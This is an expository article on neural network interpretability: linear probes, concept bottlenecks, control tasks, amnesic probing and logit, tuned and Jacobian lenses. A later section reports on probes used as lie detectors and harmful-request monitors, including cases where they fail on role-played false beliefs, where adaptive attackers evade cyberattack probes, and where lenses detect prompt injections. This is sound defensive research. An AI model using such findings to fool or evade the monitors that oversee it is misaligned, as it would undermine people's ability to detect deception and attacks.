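# Exposing intermediate features and adding output heads to make neural networks interpretable

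## Hidden layers and the ways to expose them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training on examples. It might take a photograph of a bird and output the name of the species. In between, it computes several intermediate lists of numbers that people ordinarily don't look at. This is a problem for people who have to act on the answer. A radiologist using software that grades arthritis from knee x-rays might ask whether it found a bone spur, and what grade it would have given without one. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) start from this case in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and note that ordinary networks do not typically support such questions. To address this, some researchers attach a small readable module to a finished network, some train the module along with the network, and some rebuild the network so that its answer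 has to pass through readable values.

### A network as a chain of layers

The simplest design, a feedforward network, is a chain of functions in which each works on the result of the one before. The textbook chapter *8.1 Feedforward Neural Networks* writes it as fₙ(…f₂(f₁(x))), where x is the input and every fᵢ is a layer that turns one list of numbers into another. The last layer produces the output. The earlier ones are the hidden layers, and each number in a layer's list belongs to one unit, or neuron. To compute its number, a unit multiplies every incoming value by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and puts the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves the rest alone. (Without some such step the layers would be pointless, because a chain of linear functions is just another linear function.)

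A hidden layer's activation vector is the list of numbers it produces for one input. One of the chapter's example networks recognizes handwritten digits. It takes 784 pixel values as input and has a single hidden layer of 512 units and ten outputs, one for each digit. It gets 97% of the test images right, and for each image its hidden layer produces a vector of 512 numbers that the user never sees.

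To talk about one hidden layer in particular, it helps to cut the chain there. Let g stand for everything up to and including that layer, and f for everything after it. Then

y = f(g(x)),

where y is the prediction and g(x) is the activation vector at the cut. Koh and colleagues use this notation for one special kind of network, but it fits any feedforward network and any choice of layer. Cutting later moves work from f into g and changes nothing about the network itself.

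### Why the raw numbers mean little

The simplest way to expose a hidden layer is to return its activations, g(x), along with the prediction. This rarely helps, and the textbook chapter shows why with an example small enough to check by hand. The network receives three yes/no inputs and should copy the second if the first is true, and the third otherwise. A person can build this with two hidden units, one that switches on when the first and second inputs are both true, and one that switches on when the first is false and the third is true. For the input (1, 1, 0), the activation vector is (1, 0), and anyone who knows the design can read it.

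Training on the same task produced different weights. They work about as well, with a worst-case error of 1%, but for the input (1, 1, 0) they give an activation vector of roughly (5.21, 3.79). With some algebra, one can work out that the second number is large only when the first two inputs are both true, and that the first number is positive unless the first input is false and the third is true. This takes effort even for two hidden units, and nobody does it for 512, let alone for a large language model. Another training run can also end in quite different weights.

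Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trace the problem to the training objective, which ordinarily rewards correct predictions but puts no pressure on the hidden layers to divide their work into units that people would recognise. Some units happen to follow a single concept, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several concepts with no obvious connection. In a bird classifier, one unit might respond strongly to both curved beaks and reeds in the background, so a reader could not tell from its value alone which had caused the response. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* compares units to letters of the alphabet, most of which mean nothing until they combine with others.

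One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer with d units encodes many more than d features by assigning them overlapping directions in the space of possible activation vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), calls this a hypothesis because polysemantic units can also arise when a layer has enough room for all its features. A second difficulty, independent of superposition, is that in some layers no operation singles out the individual units. The main example is the residual stream of a transformer, the design behind current language models. The residual stream is a running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Rotating every vector in that space and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would change the units' values but not the network's outputs, so the value of any one unit depends partly on an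 arbitrary choice of coordinates. If such a layer represents "curved beak", it more likely does so with a direction, which is a weighted combination of many units, than with a single unit.

### What a head adds, and what its training can change

A head is a small module that computes such a combination and turns it into something a person can read. For a single yes/no concept the usual head is

q(h) = σ(w·h + b),

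where h is the activation vector g(x), w is a list of weights with one entry per unit, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Take a layer of four units with h = (0.8, 0, 2.1, 0.3), and a "curved beak" head with w = (1.5, −2, 1, 0) and b = −2. The weighted sum is 1.2 + 0 + 2.1 + 0 − 2 = 1.3, which σ turns into about 0.79. The user now sees "curved beak: 0.79" and can ignore the four numbers behind it.

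Methods differ in how they set the weights of the head. Training begins with a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. The derivative of the loss with respect to a weight is how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Gradient descent changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes all these derivatives by working backwards from the loss through the computation that produced it. A weight that was not part of that computation has a derivative of zero, so training on that loss does not change it.

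The photograph passes through g and then q to produce the "curved beak" prediction, so the concept loss depends on the weights of both, and the person running the training has to decide whether to update g as well as q. If the network is frozen, gradient descent adjusts only q. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, draw this as a diode between the network and the head, because activations flow to the head but no gradient flows back. Since the weights in f and g don't change, the network gives exactly the same predictions as it did without the head.

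In joint training the concept loss C joins the loss T on the main task, and each weight v inside g follows both:

v ← v − η(∂T/∂v + λ ∂C/∂v).

Here η is the step size and λ sets the weight given to the concept. C contributes no gradient to the weights of f, because f is not on the path to the concept score. Those weights still end up different, because f learns from the output of g, which C has helped to shape. Adding heads to the loss can have a large effect. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network that was too deep for ordinary gradient descent to train on handwritten digits. When they added a classifier head at every sixteenth layer and let those heads contribute to the loss, the network trained successfully. They insist that these heads "are not probes", which matters because the output of such a head describes a network that the head helped to shape.

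### Four arrangements

Four ways of exposing a layer follow from these choices.

| Arrangement | What a person receives | Does the head's loss change the network? | Does the final prediction pass through the exposed values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw vector | g(x), as numbers | There is no head | Yes |
| Probe | q(g(x)), from a head on a frozen network | No | No |
| Side output | q(g(x)), from a head trained with the network | Yes | No |
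| Concept bottleneck | g(x), with one concept score per unit | Yes | Yes |

A probe is the least intrusive of the output heads. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives a simple example, in which a probe tests whether the first hidden layer of an English–French translation network encodes the language of the input. One feeds that layer's activation vectors to the probe, compares its guesses with the correct answers, adjusts the probe's weights, and repeats until the error levels off. If the final error is low enough, the layer encodes the input language.

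A concept bottleneck changes the network itself. Koh and colleagues resize one layer to have one unit per concept, and add a loss that pulls each unit towards its assigned concept. In the f(g(x)) notation, the activation vector at the cut is the list of concept scores, which is f's only input. The method needs photographs with concept labels during training, but not afterwards. Koh and colleagues train f on the true concept labels, on the scores that g produces, or jointly with g, and all three versions train g with the concept loss.

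The property in the last column of the table determines what happens when a person edits a value by hand. Suppose a birdwatcher sees that the beak is straight and changes the "curved beak" score from 0.79 to 0. In a bottleneck, f recomputes the species from the corrected scores, so the answer may change. With a side output, the answer cannot change, because f takes g(x) as input, not q. The same is true of a probe. One could try to edit g(x) itself, but Koh and colleagues point out that even when a combination of units predicts a concept well, it is not clear how to change that concept and nothing else.

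Some designs combine features of probes and concept bottlenecks. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) examines one such design, which keeps the original network frozen, as a probe does, but fits a projection from its activation vectors to concept scores and makes a new prediction from those scores. The concept scores make the new classifier readable, but it may reach its answers differently from the original network. Another design adds a side channel to a bottleneck, a direct route from input to prediction, to make up for concepts missing from the list. Editing a concept score then has an uncertain effect, because the side channel may carry the same concept.

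### Correct, present, used

Suppose the classifier receives a photograph of a curlew, names the species correctly, and returns "curved beak: 0.97". We can conclude that the network recognised the bird by its beak only if three things are true, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

Concept accuracy measures how well a network's concept scores match the labels on photographs not used in training. It is the easiest check, but it can mislead. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examines the standard dataset for this work, 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. In the version that most researchers use, all photographs of a species carry identical concept labels. A network that recognises the species could therefore get every concept right by associating each species with its labels, without inspecting the beak. It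 would be marked correct for reporting a "curved beak" even on a photograph of a curlew asleep with its beak under its wing.

In the information-theoretic sense, no hidden layer can hold more information about the bird than the pixels do, because every layer computes its numbers from the pixels. But this sense ignores how easily the information can be read. Alain and Bengio give the example of a photograph of a lion printed as raw computer code, which contains all the information in the photograph but in a form no person could quickly recognize as a lion. They propose to ask how well a linear classifier can read the property from the layer. Whether a property counts as present then depends on the head used to read it. If a probe fails, the property may still be there in a form too complicated for that probe. If a very flexible probe succeeds, it may have computed the property itself, as Barez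 and colleagues warn.

What a head reveals also depends on when it was added. A successful probe, added after training, shows what the network learned without being trained for it, whereas a successful side output or bottleneck shows what a layer holds after being trained to hold it. The difference can be considerable. In the bird experiments of Koh and colleagues, probes on an ordinary classifier got about 9% of concepts wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottlenecks.

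Even a perfectly accurate probe can't show whether the network uses the information it reads. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) demonstrates this with a tiny network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. Its hidden layer holds the values i + j, i + j + k and k, and the output step multiplies the middle value by one and the other two by zero. For the input (2, 3, 4), the hidden layer is (5, 9, 4) and the output is 9. A probe for i + j reads the 5 perfectly, but changing that 5 to 500 leaves the output at 9. Similarly, a bird classifier could hold a perfectly accurate "curved beak" value that f multiplies by zero while naming the species from the plumage. Madsen and colleagues, who set out formal conditions for a faithful explanation, treat this as the basic weakness of probes.

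Someone designed that network to make a point, but training can produce something similar. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, where the network must close each bracket with the right partner. Probes could partly read the nesting depth from a hidden layer (on the harder tasks, a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth), yet removing the directions the probes found did not reduce accuracy there. Blocking the network's link from a closing bracket back to its opening partner cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points. However, further tests suggested that the nesting information does help to set up that link, so the network left it unused only at the place where the experimenters removed it. Another limitation is that the networks had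 just two layers.

A network can also use a feature to a greater or lesser degree. The Waterbirds pictures show waterbirds and landbirds against water or land, and in the training pictures the background usually matches the bird. Ordinary classifiers do badly on the exceptions, such as a waterbird on land. According to *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), these classifiers have still learned the features of the bird, and retraining only the last layer greatly improves their results on those exceptions. So g was adequate, but f had been relying on the background. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) built on this approach in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* and reached 97% accuracy on the group of Waterbirds pictures where their classifier did worst.

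In a concept bottleneck, f takes only the concept scores as input, so its prediction can depend on nothing else. But f may give the "curved beak" score no weight, and that score may not measure the beak at all. Saralajew and colleagues examine the second problem. If the score tracks signs of the species elsewhere in the picture, f learns to treat it as evidence of the species. When a birdwatcher inspects the beak and corrects the score, the new number doesn't mean what the score meant in training, so the predicted species no longer reflects what the birdwatcher saw.

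## Heads fitted to a finished network

Fitting a probe to a finished network is fairly easy, but interpreting a successful probe is harder. The probe may detect information that the network never uses, or it may have learned to compute the answer itself.

### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose we want to know whether a bird classifier represents curved beaks, and in which layer. The usual procedure has four steps:

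1. Freeze the network's weights.
2. Run a few thousand labelled photographs through the network once, and save the activation vector of every layer for every photograph.
3. For each layer, fit a separate linear classifier that predicts "curved" or "not curved" from the saved vectors.
4. Test each classifier on photographs that played no part in the fitting, and compare the errors across layers.

For a yes/no concept, the classifier is the head σ(w·h + b) from the previous section. To choose among many classes, it computes one weighted sum per class, and the softmax function turns the sums into probabilities that add up to one. A linear head's loss has no local minima for gradient descent to get stuck in, so a poor result isn't due to an unlucky training run. Saving the vectors to disk also saves time. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images per second through one network, but could read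 back the saved vectors for 6,000 images per second.

Probes on very wide layers need too many weights. The early layers of Inception v3, an image classifier, produce a few million numbers per image, so a single probe on one of them would take up more storage than the whole network. It could also memorise its training images. Alain and Bengio therefore gave each Inception probe only 1,000 of its layer's numbers, picked at random.

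Their main experiments used two image classifiers, Inception v3 and ResNet-50, which sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The probes had to predict the same classes. In ResNet-50, a probe on the input pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error was 94% after the first of the network's 16 blocks, 77% after the eighth, and 31% after the last. The error rose from one block to the next only once, by one percentage point. The probes on Inception v3 showed the same gradual improvement.

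Linear separability, meaning how well a linear classifier can tell the classes apart, increases from layer to layer, even though the layers add no information about the photograph. This steady rise surprised Alain and Bengio because training directly pushes only the last layer towards linear separability. The rise doesn't always continue through the last layer. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that linear probes for language learners' proficiency, applied to the activations of the language model Qwen3-4B, got worse after about layer 25.

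Probe results also need a baseline. When Alain and Bengio probed a digit classifier before training, its random layers cut the probe error from 8% to 2%. A 2% error after training would therefore be little evidence of what the network had learned.

Probes can reveal faults that don't show up in the final loss. Alain and Bengio added a shortcut around the first half of the 128-layer digit network that could not be trained the ordinary way. The network then trained successfully, but probes showed no useful signal in the bypassed layers, so half of the network was doing nothing.

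### Watching a protein fold take shape

A head can be nonlinear, and it can output something other than a label. It can be the network's own output layer, applied to intermediate features (the "logit lens"), or a decoder that answers in sentences. One striking example outputs three-dimensional shapes.

AlphaFold 2 predicts how a protein folds from its sequence of amino acids. Most of the computation happens in a stack of 48 blocks, which repeatedly update tables of numbers about the sequence and about pairs of amino acids. A structure module then converts the final tables into coordinates, and normally no shape is visible until that point. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, the 2021 paper that described the system, froze the main network and trained a separate structure module for each of the 48 blocks. AlphaFold runs through the stack four times, feeding its results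 back in, so this produced 4 × 48 = 192 intermediate structures for each protein.

Viewed in order, the structures show how the prediction develops. After the first few blocks, the prediction mostly improved in small, steady steps. The network reached the final structure of a protein called LmrP within the first few blocks. It rearranged the structure of ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, several times and needed nearly its full depth to finish.

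The paper describes each intermediate structure as the network's "belief" at that block. This is a little too strong, because each structure module is itself a substantial network and may do some of the folding. An early success on an easy protein like LmrP could be largely due to the head. The ORF8 result is harder to attribute to the heads, because all 48 had the same design, yet only those on late blocks produced a good structure. The later blocks must have contributed something that the earlier ones lacked.

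### Probes against a layer trained on the concepts

The AlphaFold heads recovered what the network was trained to predict. Concepts that played no part in training are harder to recover. Koh and colleagues tested this by fitting linear probes for 112 bird concepts to an ordinary species classifier and comparing the probes with a layer trained on those concepts from the start.

| | Probe on an ordinary network | Layer trained on the concepts |
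|---|---|---|
| Birds: share of concepts wrong | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Birds: F1 score | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Knee x-rays: typical error (RMSE) | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Knee x-rays: correlation with the true values | 0.72 | 0.84 |

An error of 0.09 makes the probe look better than it is. If 10 of 100 birds have a curved beak, a head that always predicts "not curved" is wrong only 10% of the time but never finds a curved beak. The F1 score corrects for this by combining the fraction of predicted curved beaks that are real with the fraction of real curved beaks that the head detects, so a head that always predicts "not curved" would score zero.

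The probes did worse in both comparisons. The x-ray comparison is more convincing because each x-ray has its own labels, while all birds of a species share the same labels.

Koh and colleagues conclude that people who already know which concepts matter should train the network on them. A layer predictably does better at a task it was trained on, but the result is still evidence against the idea that an ordinary network will arrange its activations along the concepts an expert would choose.

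### When the probe learns the task itself

A high score can mislead as well, since a flexible probe may have computed the property itself.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a control task for probes that label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. The control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

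In the sentence "the dog chased the cat", the real labels are determiner, noun, verb, determiner, noun. The random draw might make "the" a verb, "dog" a preposition, "chased" a noun and "cat" an adverb. After training on many sentences, one probe gets all five real labels right but only two of the random ones, both for "the", so its selectivity is 100% − 40% = 60 points. Another probe gets all five right on both tasks, so its selectivity is zero. Its perfect score on the real task is weak evidence about the network, because it could have memorised the real labels too.

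Hewitt and Liang ran this test on ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are too similar in accuracy to choose between them on that basis. The control task shows that the largest probe can memorise nearly everything, and that even the linear one memorises a lot. It can also change conclusions about where a network encodes information. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps a probe that memorises.

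The method assumes that the network's activations can't help with random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its probe uses a prompt to the language model instead of an added classifier, and it got 74% of the random labels right. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Low selectivity may therefore mean that the activations themselves make random labels easy to learn.

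Researchers still use control tasks, and now tailor them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the right answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The probes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The real probes beat their controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

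### Information the network has no use for

A selective probe can still find information that does not help the network do its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that knowing the tense could not help. Yet for one of the network designs, a probe could tell past from present in new sentences 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the same design trained on mixed tenses, the probe's accuracy was 82.9%.

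Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. In a related experiment, starting from random word vectors instead lowered the probe's accuracy for that design from 82% to 61%. The probe had therefore mostly detected information from the earlier training, and its score did not measure what the network needed for its task.

### Erasing what the probe finds

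If a network uses a property, removing that property should hurt its performance. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Amnesic Probing*. They fit a linear probe to the activation vectors, strip every vector of the direction the probe reads, and fit another probe to what remains, repeating until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they run the rest of the network on the altered vectors.

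For a probe with weights w, removing the direction means computing

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w.

With h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), w·h is 4 and w·w is 2, so h′ = (3, 1) − 2(1, 1) = (1, −1). The probe's weighted sum is now 1 − 1 = 0, and it would be zero for any starting vector. The part of h at right angles to w is unchanged.

Any damage to the activations might hurt the network, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. They tested BERT, a language model that predicts the words of a sentence. It predicted about 94% of the words correctly when they weren't hidden from it.

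| Property erased | Probe accuracy before erasing | Word prediction after erasing | After erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe identified phrase starts far more accurately than always guessing the most common answer, which would be right 59% of the time, but erasing phrase starts did not hurt BERT's performance. Across the six properties Elazar and colleagues studied, probe accuracy had no detectable relationship with the damage from erasing. When BERT had to predict hidden words, which is closer to how it was trained, erasing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by only about a point. Elazar and colleagues caution that the network may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer use them by the layer where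 the erasing was done.

The erasing procedure can remove much more than the property it targets. To remove grammatical relations, it took out 738 directions from a layer of 768 units. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments and found that in two of them random erasure did more damage than targeted erasure. They then tried two gentler methods, which need to remove only one direction per class. For detailed parts of speech, these methods cut word prediction accuracy from 94% to between 65% and 71%, while random erasure on the same scale had almost no effect. For the 12 broad types in the table, the drop shrank from 32 points to between 4 and 7. BERT does seem to use parts of speech, but much of the original effect came from erasing other information.

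### The same gap in newer models

Larger models still contain information that they don't use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked at cases where a language model picked the wrong answer from about 50 candidates. A probe on the final layer still found the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. They ranked the features by how closely each aligns with the probe, then by how strongly each affects the model's answer of "True" or "False". The top 100 of each ranking shared only 12 features. Removing shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers,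 while removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. On statements not used for the ranking, the gap was smaller (12% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features), so the probe-only features had some effect on the answers.

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tracked the gap between what probes can read from a model and what the model's answers reflect, using six Pythia models saved at eight stages of training. By step 1,000, probes could read the target property almost perfectly in every model, even though the largest model's answers were barely better than chance. Xun then pushed the activations along the direction that the probe reads. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and stage, this had no clear effect beyond that of a push in a random direction. Xun pushed at only one layer at a time, so a more elaborate intervention might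 have worked.

A failed probe also doesn't prove that a layer is unimportant to the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects, copying activations from one image's run into another's. In the middle layers, this changed the predicted count, even though probes there recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well from activations at the objects' positions, but copying those activations did not change the prediction.

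### Inputs unlike the training data

Some people use probes to detect when a language model lies or when a user asks for help with an attack, and don't need to know how the network reaches its answer. Their main concern is whether the probe still works on inputs that differ from its training examples.

Probes trained to tell true statements from false ones have a mixed record. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Azaria and Mitchell trained such probes in 2023, and that Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that they fail on simple negation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that this failure depends on the layer. Probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on those facts from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of the same facts, however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0,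 classifying true statements as false and false ones as true. The problem disappeared in the middle layers, but accuracy on the original facts could not have shown which layers to use.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and ethical statements. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind they were trained on and transferred well to the other four. Their scores fell to about 0.55 when the model had changed its answer to agree with the user. Training on all kinds of examples together fixed this, so a single direction can work across all of them. But pushing the activations along that general direction made the model's answers slightly worse, whereas directions specific to one kind of truth improved them, so the model apparently doesn't rely on the direction that is most useful for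 detecting truth.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. Most did well on Llama 3.3 70B, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94, when the true answers came from a helpful assistant and the false ones from the character. But in that test, the instructions alone were enough to distinguish true answers from false ones. When both kinds of answer followed the character's instructions, the AUROCs of several probes fell sharply. One probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers the question "Did you lie?", dropped from 0.90 to 0.33.

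Another of their tests suggests a reason. They asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, then showed the model a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes did worse than chance, favouring the answer that followed the instruction over the true one. The exception had its direction reversed and failed elsewhere. In most of the training examples, honesty and obedience had coincided. von Klinski and colleagues added examples in which the model is told to answer falsely, and the resulting linear probe scored 0.98 on the harder character test. They expect that other confusions remain to be found.

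Some detectors remain useful on datasets they weren't trained on. *DRIFT* (2026) trained a detector of factual errors on one dataset at a time and mostly got AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.88 on the others, well below what probes achieve on data like their training data.

Google DeepMind considers probes good enough to use in its products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Because the model computes its activations anyway, the probes need less than a ten-thousandth of the computation required for a language model to check each request. Existing designs trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, partly because they averaged the scores of individual words, which can hide a brief harmful passage in a long document. Using the highest score instead helped. The best system used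 the probe for clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to a language model, which produced fewer errors than using either alone. But attackers who adapted to the probes succeeded about as often as before.

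## Reading intermediate layers with the model's own output head

Each probe needs labelled examples of the property it detects. A language model's output head, which is already trained to predict the next word, often gives sensible results when applied to earlier layers too. This requires no labels, and nobody has to choose a concept in advance, because the head can output any word in the model's vocabulary.

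### The running vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one activation vector for each. The largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers. Each layer adds to the token's running total, the residual stream:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ),

where hₗ is a token's vector at layer l and Fₗ is what the layer computes. (Fₗ also draws on the vectors of earlier tokens.) After the last layer, the model normalises the vector, which brings its entries to a standard scale, and multiplies it by an output matrix W with one row per token in the vocabulary. The result is a score, or logit, for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

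Since the layers only add, the final vector equals hₗ plus everything that later layers contribute. Leaving out those later contributions gives the logit lens:

LogitLens(hₗ) = softmax(W · norm(hₗ)).

Applying the model's output head to layer l shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*, and noted that it could have failed. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer without losing any information, and applying the output matrix to the intermediate vectors would then give meaningless predictions. The post suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to its input vector, which keeps the same coordinate system unless the layer learns to change it, and training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

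### A three-word example

For example, a model with three layers and vectors of two numbers might receive the prompt "The curlew's beak is". Its output matrix has the rows (3, 0) for "curved", (2, 2) for "long" and (0, 3) for "the". The vector is (1, 7) after layer 1, then layer 2 adds (6, 0) and layer 3 adds (0, −6).

Normalising a vector means dividing it by the root mean square of its entries. For (1, 7), the root mean square is √((1 + 49)/2) = 5, so the normalised vector is (0.2, 1.4). The score for "curved" is 3 × 0.2 + 0 × 1.4 = 0.6. The other two scores are 3.2 and 4.2, and softmax converts the three scores into probabilities of 2%, 26% and 72%.

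| After layer | Running vector | Normalised | "curved" | "long" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 7) | (0.2, 1.4) | 2% | 26% | 72% |
| 2 | (7, 7) | (1, 1) | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| 3 | (7, 1) | (1.4, 0.2) | 72% | 26% | 2% |

The last row is the model's actual prediction. The KL divergence, Σ p log₂(p/q), is a common measure of how much an earlier row differs from it, where p is a word's final probability, q is its earlier probability, and the sum runs over all words. It is zero when the two rows are the same. Here it falls from 3.6 bits after layer 1 to 0.9 after layer 2.

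GPT-2 behaves somewhat like this. In nostalgebraist's examples, the earliest layers often give nonsense, later ones give words of roughly the right kind, and the middle layers usually have the final answer among their top candidates. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens first gives "oreceptor" and later settles on "oregressive".

The post also describes a case where the lens misses something. GPT-2 correctly repeated the word "plasma" from earlier in the text, so it must have kept some record of the word. But at the position where GPT-2 had to produce it, the lens ranked "plasma" low until the very last layers. The opposite error is also possible, because later layers can overwrite a word that ranks first in the middle of the network (*PatchLens*, 2026).

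### Where the logit lens breaks

Suppose layer 1 of the curlew model stored its two numbers in reverse order and layer 2 swapped them back. The model's prediction would be the same, but after layer 1 the lens would read (7, 1) and give "curved" a probability of 72%, even though the numbers in their original order still favor "the".

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the pattern of variation in the activation vectors drifts from layer to layer, often with a sharp change at the end. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often just the input token.

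The readings can also systematically favour some words over others. Belrose and colleagues averaged them over many texts and found that, in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average reading differed from the average final prediction by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, a small Pythia model differed from one about 75 times its size by only 0.0068 bits.

### The tuned lens

To correct this, Belrose and colleagues add a small learned correction for each layer:

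TunedLens(hₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ).

The matrix Aₗ converts the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer. In the reversed curlew model, it would swap the two numbers back. The constant bₗ approximates what later layers add on average. The model stays frozen while training adjusts Aₗ and bₗ to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's output and the model's final prediction. Because the target is the model's prediction and not the correct next word, training doesn't push the lens to learn information that the model doesn't use, as can happen with ordinary probes. Training takes less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors.

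Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on GPT-2, GPT-Neo, BLOOM, OPT, Pythia and GPT-NeoX models with up to 20 billion parameters. They measured error by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a prediction leaves open. The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens in every case, and much less bias.

They also checked whether the lens depends on the same features as the model. First they searched for the directions in the residual stream whose removal changed the lens's output most, and then they removed those directions from the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. In a second test, on Pythia 160M, they replaced the values along the ten most important directions with values from an unrelated text.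 The outputs of the lens and the model tended to shift in similar ways, somewhat more so than with the logit lens.

The tuned lens was less convincing in its proposed use as a detector of prompt injections (instructions hidden in a text to hijack the model). The sequence of its readings detected them almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. But a simpler detector using one middle layer's activations was perfect on all five, and did worse than the tuned lens on only one of the nine.

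### Intermediate steps and the Jacobian lens

A lens that predicts the final answer well may be a poor guide to how the model reaches it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) compares lenses on questions with a known intermediate step. In one example, the model has to work out "Mars" before it can answer "red". On a scale where the last layer is 100, the tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards. The logit lens did show "Mars" and then "red", but below layer 58 it gave only fragments such as "vah".

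The tuned lens skips ahead to the model's final output because it is trained to predict that output from earlier layers. In the first third of the network, its advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the constant bₗ, which is the same for every input. An early-layer reading from a tuned lens may therefore contain no information about the input text.

Gurnee and colleagues propose the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They compute how a small change in each entry of hₗ would change the final-layer vector, both for the same token and for all later ones, and average the result over 1,000 passages of text. This gives a matrix Jₗ for each layer, and the reading is

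softmax(W · norm(Jₗhₗ)).

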